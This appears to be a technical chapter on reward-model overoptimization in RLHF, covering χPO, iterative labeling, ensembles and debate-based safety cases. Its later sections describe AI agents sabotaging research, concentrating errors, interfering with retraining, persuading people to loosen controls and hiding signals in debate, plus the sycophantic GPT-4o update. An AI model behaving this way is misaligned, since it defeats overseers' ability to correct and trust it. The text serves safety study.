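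The guarantee only compares the learned policy with policies that the data cover. If C's true reward were 1, pessimism would still avoid C and lose 0.3 compared with the best policy. When labelers compare whole responses, the data must also cover whole responses. Zhan and colleagues show that the density ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the target policy is twice as likely as the data policy to take each of 50 steps, the ratio can be about $10^{15}$. They prove that good coverage at each step is not generally enough to learn from comparisons of whole responses.

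The other obstacle is computation, because finding the worst plausible reward requires a separate optimization for every candidate policy. Zhan and colleagues call this planning step "computationally hard in general" and suggest replacing the strict limit on plausible rewards with a penalty. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that an explicit penalty based on the largest gap between any two plausible rewards is also intractable for general function classes.

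### Caution in a training loss

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that works with existing training code. It subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each response's score and passes the result to PPO. This is more conservative than penalizing a policy's average features, because uncertainties in opposite directions can no longer cancel. The uncertainty formula also assumes a linear reward, so a developer with a neural reward model has to approximate it.

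Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid estimating uncertainty by imagining an adversary who chooses the reward function to minimize the sum of the maximum-likelihood loss and the policy's expected reward. The adversary gains little by lowering the score of a well-compared response, because that raises the loss, but can lower the score of a response that labelers never compared without raising the loss. The best policy against this adversary therefore avoids responses that the data don't support.

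Under some regularity conditions, researchers can swap the order of the two optimizations and write the reward in terms of the policy, as in DPO. This gives regularized preference optimization (RPO), whose loss is the DPO loss plus a supervised loss for imitating responses that the data cover, such as the preferred ones.

In one example, the only comparison is between responses K and L, and the labeler preferred K. A third response, M, is the worst but appears in no comparison. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of K's probability to L's, so a policy that never returns L minimizes it even if it returns K half the time and M half the time. If $-\log\pi(K)$ is added to the loss, only the policy that always returns K minimizes it. Changing $\beta$ would not have the same effect, because it changes how strongly each labeled pair moves the policy but not the direction.

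Liu and colleagues report that RPO beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 for two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models. They also prove a regret bound that needs coverage of only the comparison policy. However, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues point out that such guarantees for DPO with a supervised loss require a convex policy class. Roughly, mixing two policies in the class must give another policy in the class, which isn't true of language models with a fixed architecture. Huang and colleagues construct a nonconvex case in which the method fails.

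### Chi-squared preference optimization

Zhu and colleagues saw the usual KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. Adding the chi-squared divergence to the penalty lowers this limit to about $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the two limits are roughly 500 million and 21. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence also directly limits the average coverage coefficient, which in turn limits the reward error.

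Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), changes one part of DPO. Write $q(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, as before. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log q$, and $\chi$PO replaces it with

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(q(x,y)+\log q(x,y)\big).$$

Training then proceeds in three steps:

1. Compute this implicit reward for the preferred and the rejected response in each labeled pair.
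2. Clip the difference to lie between $-2R$ and $2R$, which is twice as wide as the range of true reward differences.
3. Adjust the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Multiplying a response's probability by 100 adds $4.6\beta$ to DPO's implicit reward but about $104\beta$ to $\chi$PO's. A $\chi$PO policy can therefore represent a strong preference without making the preferred response enormously more likely. $\chi$PO keeps the logarithm so that every probability stays above 0. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy gives some responses probability 0, as InferenceTimePessimism does, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy.

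Applying both penalties to the learned rewards in the three-response example gives the following optimal policies.

| $\beta$ | C's share, KL only | True reward, KL only | C's share, with chi-squared | True reward, with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.7% | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | more than 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.6% | 0.69 |

With the chi-squared term, the developer can lower $\beta$ far enough for B to replace A before C becomes dominant. The protection is limited, since at $\beta=0.001$ the policy returns C about 30% of the time.

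With a well-chosen $\beta$, the regret of $\chi$PO against any policy $\pi^\ast$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^\ast}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C_{\pi^\ast}$ is the average coverage coefficient of $\pi^\ast$, $|\Pi|$ is the size of the policy class and $V$ bounds the differences in implicit reward. The policy class must contain the optimal policy for the new penalty. The best $\beta$ depends on $C_{\pi^\ast}$, which a developer doesn't know. A default setting works for every $\pi^\ast$ at once, but the bound then grows with $C_{\pi^\ast}$ instead of its square root.

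Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which $\chi$PO's regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, while DPO's shrinks only as $1/\log n$ for any choice of $\beta$. With a million comparisons, and ignoring constants, these rates give regrets of 0.001 for $\chi$PO and 0.07 for DPO. $\chi$PO's guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with coverage of only a single policy for general preferences, which may contain cycles.

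They tested the method on Reddit summaries. Each win rate is an average over three training runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, with $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the difference between $\chi$PO and DPO is smaller than the standard errors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that $\chi$PO tolerates weak penalties and long training, but not that it produces a better policy than well-tuned DPO. $\chi$PO can also still overoptimize, since it lost more than 8 points between two and four passes at $\beta=0.05$.

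### Labeling the new policy's responses

Caution cannot tell whether an uncertain response is good. Labels can. Xiong and colleagues describe a loop that starts from an existing data set, if there is one, and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the reward model to all comparisons collected so far.
2. Compute the main policy, which maximizes the fitted reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.
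3. Choose a second policy to supply the other response in each pair. If the existing data already cover the best policy well, the reference policy will do. Otherwise, choose a policy whose responses differ from the main policy's in ways that past comparisons leave uncertain.
4. Draw new prompts, sample one response from each policy and have people compare them.

Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic and the developers of Llama 2 typically repeated such a loop about once a week. The Llama 2 developers started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with their methods reached a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the methods outperformed DPO on fixed data.

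Suppose a developer trains a policy on the learned reward from the three-response example with $\beta=0.05$, so that it returns C about half the time. Among 100 comparisons between that policy's responses, about 50 pair C with A or B. The same number of comparisons from the original labeling distribution would include only 0.2 such pairs on average. Labelers prefer B to C 67% of the time, so the new comparisons should soon show that C's score is too high.

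The refitted reward model has a new in-distribution guarantee, which covers responses from the policy that returned C. The model may still overrate some other response that this policy almost never produces, and training on the new scores can make that response common. The new batch also can't support the old claims by itself, because only about 3 of its 100 comparisons involve A. This is a reason to keep the earlier data.

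For linear rewards, Xiong and colleagues use a lemma that limits how often a new comparison can be highly uncertain given all earlier ones. The limit exists because each such comparison gives a more precise estimate of part of the weight vector. With 4,096 features and typical constants set to 1, the limit is about 16,000 comparisons. A neural network whose features change during training has no such limit.

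### How each round improves the next

The loop above uses the second policy to explore. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that simply repeating on-policy training can be enough. Each round of their version of on-policy DPO samples pairs from the current policy, labels them and trains a new policy on that batch with the DPO loss. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target policy, so its responses better cover those of the target. The next batch is then more informative, and the error falls further. They call this effect the coverage improvement principle.

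Let $r_k$ be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient within distance $r$. With $n$ comparisons per round, the proof gives

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ depends on the features, the reward range and, logarithmically, on $n$. In the worst case $C(r)$ is $e^{2r}$. The table starts from a distance of 5 and sets $n$ so that the first round halves it.

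| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

After the third round, only larger batches reduce the distance much. If the developer had collected all four batches from the initial policy, the coefficient would have stayed at 22,000 and the final distance would be 1.25. With batches a tenth of the size, the formula gives a distance of 7.9 after the first round, which is worse than the starting point, so the argument doesn't guarantee any improvement.

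The theorem requires about $\log(R/\epsilon)$ rounds to reach an error of $\epsilon$ from a starting distance of at most $R$. Each round uses a batch of order $C(R)$ or $R^2/\epsilon^2$, whichever is larger. Any method that uses only comparisons from the initial policy needs on the order of $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ of them in the worst case. For $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the multi-round method needs roughly 90,000 comparisons in total, and a method limited to the initial policy needs 2.2 million. Both figures include the initial coverage coefficient, because the first batch in the multi-round method also comes from the initial policy.

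The result needs several conditions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and come from the true preferences.
- Each policy equals the initial policy reweighted by the exponential of a linear score, and the target is one of these policies.
- The target's responses vary in every feature that matters.
- Coverage worsens in a sufficiently regular way as the distance from the target grows.

Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that removes the dependence on initial coverage and needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to keep the largest prediction uncertainty low. Choosing that set requires a calculation over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for free text.

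In their experiments, a reward model supplied the new labels. On Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data got worse after one pass. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the labeler. The original model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0%, and three passes of DPO on fixed data raised it to 41.3%. The on-policy methods gave these results:

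| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| REBEL | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with reward calibration | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL trains a policy's implicit rewards to match the differences between a reward model's scores. It penalizes movement from the previous round's policy rather than the original one, so the effect of the reward accumulates. Running $K$ rounds with the same reward has the same effect as running one round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. In the three-response example, four rounds at $\beta=0.2$ would raise C's share from 0.7% to 50%, although each round changes the policy only modestly. The calibrated version subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds have already used. REBEL's decline in the table is under one point, which is only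 weak evidence for this explanation.

Using a reward model to label the new pairs makes iteration inexpensive, but it does not re-establish a guarantee of accuracy on human preferences. Kim and colleagues note that the policy's preferences converge to the labeler's. If a labeler such as ArmoRM overrates a kind of response, more rounds will train the policy to reproduce that error more closely.

### Reward-model ensembles

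Human labels are expensive, so a developer needs to know which new responses are most worth labeling. One indicator is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. The models should agree on responses whose scores are constrained by the training data, but they may differ on others. When they differ, the developer can either lower the response's score or send the response to labelers.

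Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both for training policies and for choosing among sampled responses. Optimizing against one reward model often failed to raise the scores given by another trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem, and those whose members had been pretrained from different random starting points generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles did not reduce some kinds of overoptimization, because all their members made similar errors.

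The arithmetic explains why adding members has limited value. Suppose each model's error on a response is a shared part $b$ plus an independent part with standard deviation $s$. The typical error of the average of $k$ models is then

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{s^2}{k}}.$$

With $b=s=0.5$, the ensemble's error is 0.71 for one model, 0.55 for five and never less than 0.5, however many models are added. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that unbiased ensembles converge to the policy for the true reward, while ensembles with a shared bias converge to the policy for the biased reward. Disagreement among the models reveals only their independent errors, so if five reward models all score C at 1, the ensemble gives no warning about C.

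### Searching for errors with a game

Ordinary sampling may rarely produce the responses on which an ensemble disagrees. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, from October 2026, describes a search for them as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. One language model, the Leader, writes a response to a prompt. A second, the Follower, reads it and writes an alternative. The Follower's objective is to maximize the ensemble's disagreement about which response is better, while the Leader's is to keep that disagreement low. KL penalties keep both models near their starting points.

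In one experiment, five preference models were trained on separate parts of UltraFeedback, using labels from a language model. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble was 92.0% accurate on the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% accurate on the tenth with the most. But disagreement is a limited guide to which predictions are wrong. An incorrect prediction had higher disagreement than a correct one only 67% of the time, and the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of all errors. The 8% error rate where the models agreed most closely is consistent with them making the same mistakes.

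They then compared the trained players with their starting models on new prompts. They flagged a comparison if its disagreement was high enough to place it in the top tenth of the starting models' comparisons.

| Share of generated comparisons | Starting models | Trained players |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged, with the ensemble wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Ensemble wrong, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

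The game more than doubled the number of flagged errors per generated comparison, but only 30% of the trained players' flagged comparisons were errors, compared with about 44% of the starting models'. A developer who can generate text cheaply and pays mainly for labels would therefore have found more errors per label by sampling from the starting models and keeping the most disputed comparisons. The game could still be worthwhile if it finds errors that ordinary sampling misses, but these counts don't measure that.

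The experiments used small models and simple tasks, and the "errors" are disagreements with labels from a language model, not from people. The researchers have not yet tested whether retraining on the comparisons they found makes the ensemble more accurate or improves a policy trained on it.

### Choosing among the remedies

The remedies can work together. For instance, a chi-squared penalty can limit the damage from reward errors between labeling rounds, and ensemble disagreement can help decide what to label in the next round.

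| Remedy | New labels | Computation | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward | None | Very high for neural networks | The plausible set contains the true reward, and the data cover a good policy | The policy barely improves on the reference policy, or does worse than its cautious estimate |
| DPO with a supervised loss | None | Close to DPO | A convex policy class, for the guarantee | Preferred responses keep losing probability to kinds of text absent from the data |
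| $\chi$PO | None | Close to DPO | Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded implicit rewards and a suitable $\beta$ | Win rate falls with further training, or many reward differences reach the clipping limit |
| Iterative labeling | A batch every round | Repeated sampling and training | Accurate labels and large enough batches | Accuracy on the latest policy's responses does not recover after refitting |
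| Ensemble | None for caution, some for checking | Several reward models | Errors are mostly independent | Members agree on responses that labelers reject |
| Adversarial search | Labels for flagged pairs | An ensemble and two more policies | Disagreement marks errors | Labelers confirm few errors, or retraining doesn't improve accuracy on the policy's own responses |

HyPO also needs no new labels. It samples from the current policy to compute its KL penalty, but this penalty has the same weakness as other KL penalties.

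The developer can see most of these signs only by continuing to label some of the current policy's responses, even when the remedy needs no labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, 200 independent comparisons are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. A fall from 75% to 50% would show up, but a decline of a few points per round could go unnoticed for several rounds.

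## Judging a safety claim that rests on reward accuracy

An unnoticed loss of accuracy matters more when one bad response can do serious harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user received two responses a week and one response in 100,000 were harmful, about 10,000 people a week would receive a harmful one. That may be acceptable if the harm is a spoiled dinner, but not if it is a death.

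The failure rate also depends on the distribution. If a developer measured it on the reference policy's outputs, and the trained policy is 100 times as likely to give harmful responses, the weekly total rises to a million.

The requirement is far stricter when even one failure is unacceptable. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion responses below 1%, the failure rate must be below about one in 100 billion. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

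### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions can matter much. The outcome depends on average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. An average-error guarantee is useful in such situations because developers can train on the cases that arise and correct mistakes before they add up to serious harm.

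Christiano's formal version compares an AI system with an aligned one, which acts as people would want. Suppose the system makes $T$ decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most utility that one decision can cost if all later decisions are aligned. Let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system in use has learned from new data. The goal is for the total loss compared with the aligned system to be at most of order

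$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision then shrinks as $T$ grows. With a billion decisions and $k = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 3% of the largest possible loss, $\rho T$. With $k = 100{,}000$, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so slow retraining can make it useless.

The standard proof of such a bound requires a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. Christiano gives an informal argument that neural networks should behave similarly. The argument also assumes a good training objective. Retraining helps a policy adapt to new inputs, but if the reward favors the wrong responses, retraining reinforces them. Low stakes don't ensure safety either, because many small changes can add up to a disaster if people don't understand what the system is doing.

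In a high-stakes setting, one decision can cause irreversible harm, so $\rho$ is close to everything at stake and retraining comes too late. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute similarly argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that researchers can normally try something, observe the result and correct it, but some alignment tasks may not offer a safe way to do this.

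### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger it considers is sabotage by the agent, such as producing false results.

People may be unable to judge this agent's work directly, so developers would train it through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another challenges it, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The reward therefore comes from a learned predictor of human judgment, as it does in RLHF. The safety case makes four main claims:

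1. **Training performance.** The agent has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. Evidence would include rewards that have leveled off and a guarantee that the agent hasn't avoided strategies that would have earned more.
2. **Correctness.** An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. **Stability in deployment.** The error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, $\varepsilon$, because training continues. Every answer and action is subject to debate, and developers retrain the agent every $k$ steps.
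4. **Tolerance of errors.** Sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions, more than the agent can take at this error rate before developers reset it.

The stability claim extends the argument from training to deployment. It relies on developers continuing to train the agent on new cases, much as iterative labeling renews a reward model's guarantee, so it doesn't assume that good behavior in training generalizes to those cases. Developers must retrain often enough, update every copy of the agent, and prevent the agent from interfering.

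Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the claim in terms of total loss, which adds a term to Christiano's bound:

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T\big).$$

The added term, $\rho\varepsilon'T$, is the loss from mistakes that remain after successful training. With $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 1\%$, this loss and the loss from delayed learning are each $10{,}000\rho$ after a million decisions. After 100 million, the loss from delayed learning is $100{,}000\rho$, while the loss from remaining mistakes is $1{,}000{,}000\rho$. Faster retraining reduces only the loss from delayed learning.

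The tolerance claim depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run contains ten or more is about one in nine million. But the average error rate is the same if one run in ten contains ten bad actions and the others contain none. An average-error guarantee can't rule out this pattern, and an agent trying to cause harm would have reason to concentrate its errors.

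Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the stability and tolerance claims fail in high-stakes settings. Developers could not rely on correcting the agent after a mistake, and the agent might behave well in training but differently in deployment. They expect that evaluating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them would solve only part of the problem. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

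### Criticism since the sketch

In a forum discussion of the sketch, Marie Buhl (Marie_DB) called the low-stakes claim its weakest part. One reason is that the deployment rules might not hold, because the agent could persuade people to relax them or interfere with its own continued training. Such interference would also undermine the stability claim.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the sketch, is more skeptical of human judgment. It still describes continued training as a promising response to distribution shift, but it raises concerns about research tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train agents to win approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

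They also argue that errors may be correlated, since AI agents share weights and training data and human reviewers share biases. Ten studies that rely on the same false assumption provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Existing debate methods don't adequately account for such correlations when combining evidence into a safety assessment. These criticisms weaken the sketch's claim that success in debate implies correctness, but leave its method for handling distribution shift largely intact.

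*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that correct verdicts don't determine everything a debate communicates. For instance, a debater asked whether a bridge is unsafe could answer correctly while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater reports a probability at each of $T$ steps and shifts every report by a small amount $\Delta$ to signal something else. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$ until there is nothing left to reveal, yet small shifts barely affect the debater's chance of winning.

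The paper's partial remedy is to check the average shift over $W$ steps. This can detect persistent shifts about $\sqrt W$ times smaller (ten times smaller for $W = 100$), but the judge has to do more work. The result concerns one kind of hidden signal in a theoretical model, so it doesn't show how often language models would behave this way.

A broader objection from safety engineers is that AI safety cases focus too much on the decision to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In other safety-critical industries, a safety case covers a system from early design until retirement. For a reward model, developers would also have to explain how they chose the labelers and what evidence would make them withdraw the policy.

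*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports experiments on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, lists tasks without automatic evaluation as future work, although these are the tasks where developers most need debate.

### Accurate predictions of flawed judgments

The debate sketch requires that the simulated judge match human judges and that human judges be right about the world. An in-distribution guarantee can support only the first requirement. More comparisons can help a model predict labelers' choices without correcting the labelers' mistakes.

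Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of the truth, is a good example. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that labelers were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how this preference enters the learned reward and how training then strengthens it.

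Suppose half of the reference policy's responses endorse a user's mistaken belief, and labelers prefer an endorsing response to a correcting one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the endorsing response's true reward is about 0.2 higher. If rewards don't differ in any other way, the optimal KL-penalized policy endorses the mistake 55% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.05$. This can happen even when the reward model matches $r^\ast$ exactly on every response, so even a pointwise guarantee wouldn't prevent it.

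### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began a full rollback on April 28.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

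Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its deployment process. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

An in-distribution accuracy guarantee does not establish that the responses users approve of also serve them well. A reward model that predicted thumbs-up ratings perfectly would still reward sycophancy wherever users rate it highly.

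Separate guarantees for each reward signal wouldn't have shown that the combination was a good target either. Suppose the main signal lowers a sycophantic response's score by 1 and the user-rating signal raises it by 2. The net effect is −0.7 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but +0.2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Changing the weights this way makes training start to encourage sycophancy, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

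More labels of the same kind might not have helped. The users in the A/B tests were already judging the new model's own responses, so a shift away from the tested responses can't explain their approval. Errors on unfamiliar responses may also have contributed, but OpenAI's account gives no accuracy figures for its reward models. Testing for something different, such as whether the model corrects a user's mistake, would have been more likely to reveal the problem. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

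The rollback shows why it is useful to be able to correct a system quickly. But it couldn't undo any harm to a user who had already acted on bad advice, so a deployment that is low-stakes for most conversations can still be high-stakes for a few.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use these questions to look for specific failures:

1. **Which distribution did the test use?** A reward model can be much less accurate on the policy's responses than on its own data source, as Razin and colleagues found. A reviewer who saw only the higher figure would overestimate its accuracy in use.

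2. **What target did the labels measure?** User approval was a poor measure of whether GPT-4o's responses were good for people. The reviewer should ask for a test whose labels don't share the training labels' likely biases.

3. **Which error measure did the developer report?** Pairwise accuracy can't support a claim about the size of the harm, because it stays the same however bad the worst response is.

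4. **How far has the policy moved?** Training can make an overrated response common without any change in the reward model, as it did with C in the three-response example. The developer should report the KL divergence and mean density ratio for the current policy, along with new labels on its responses.

5. **How often does the developer renew the labels?** If a policy writes a million responses between updates, it can repeat a new mistake throughout that period. The reviewer should also check who supplies the labels, since a reward model used as the labeler can pass on its own errors in every round.

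6. **What could the worst single error cost?** If the harm is irreversible, a low average error and a plan to retrain are not enough. The developer needs a safeguard that stops the action before it takes effect, and evidence that the safeguard works on the rare cases where the reward model fails.
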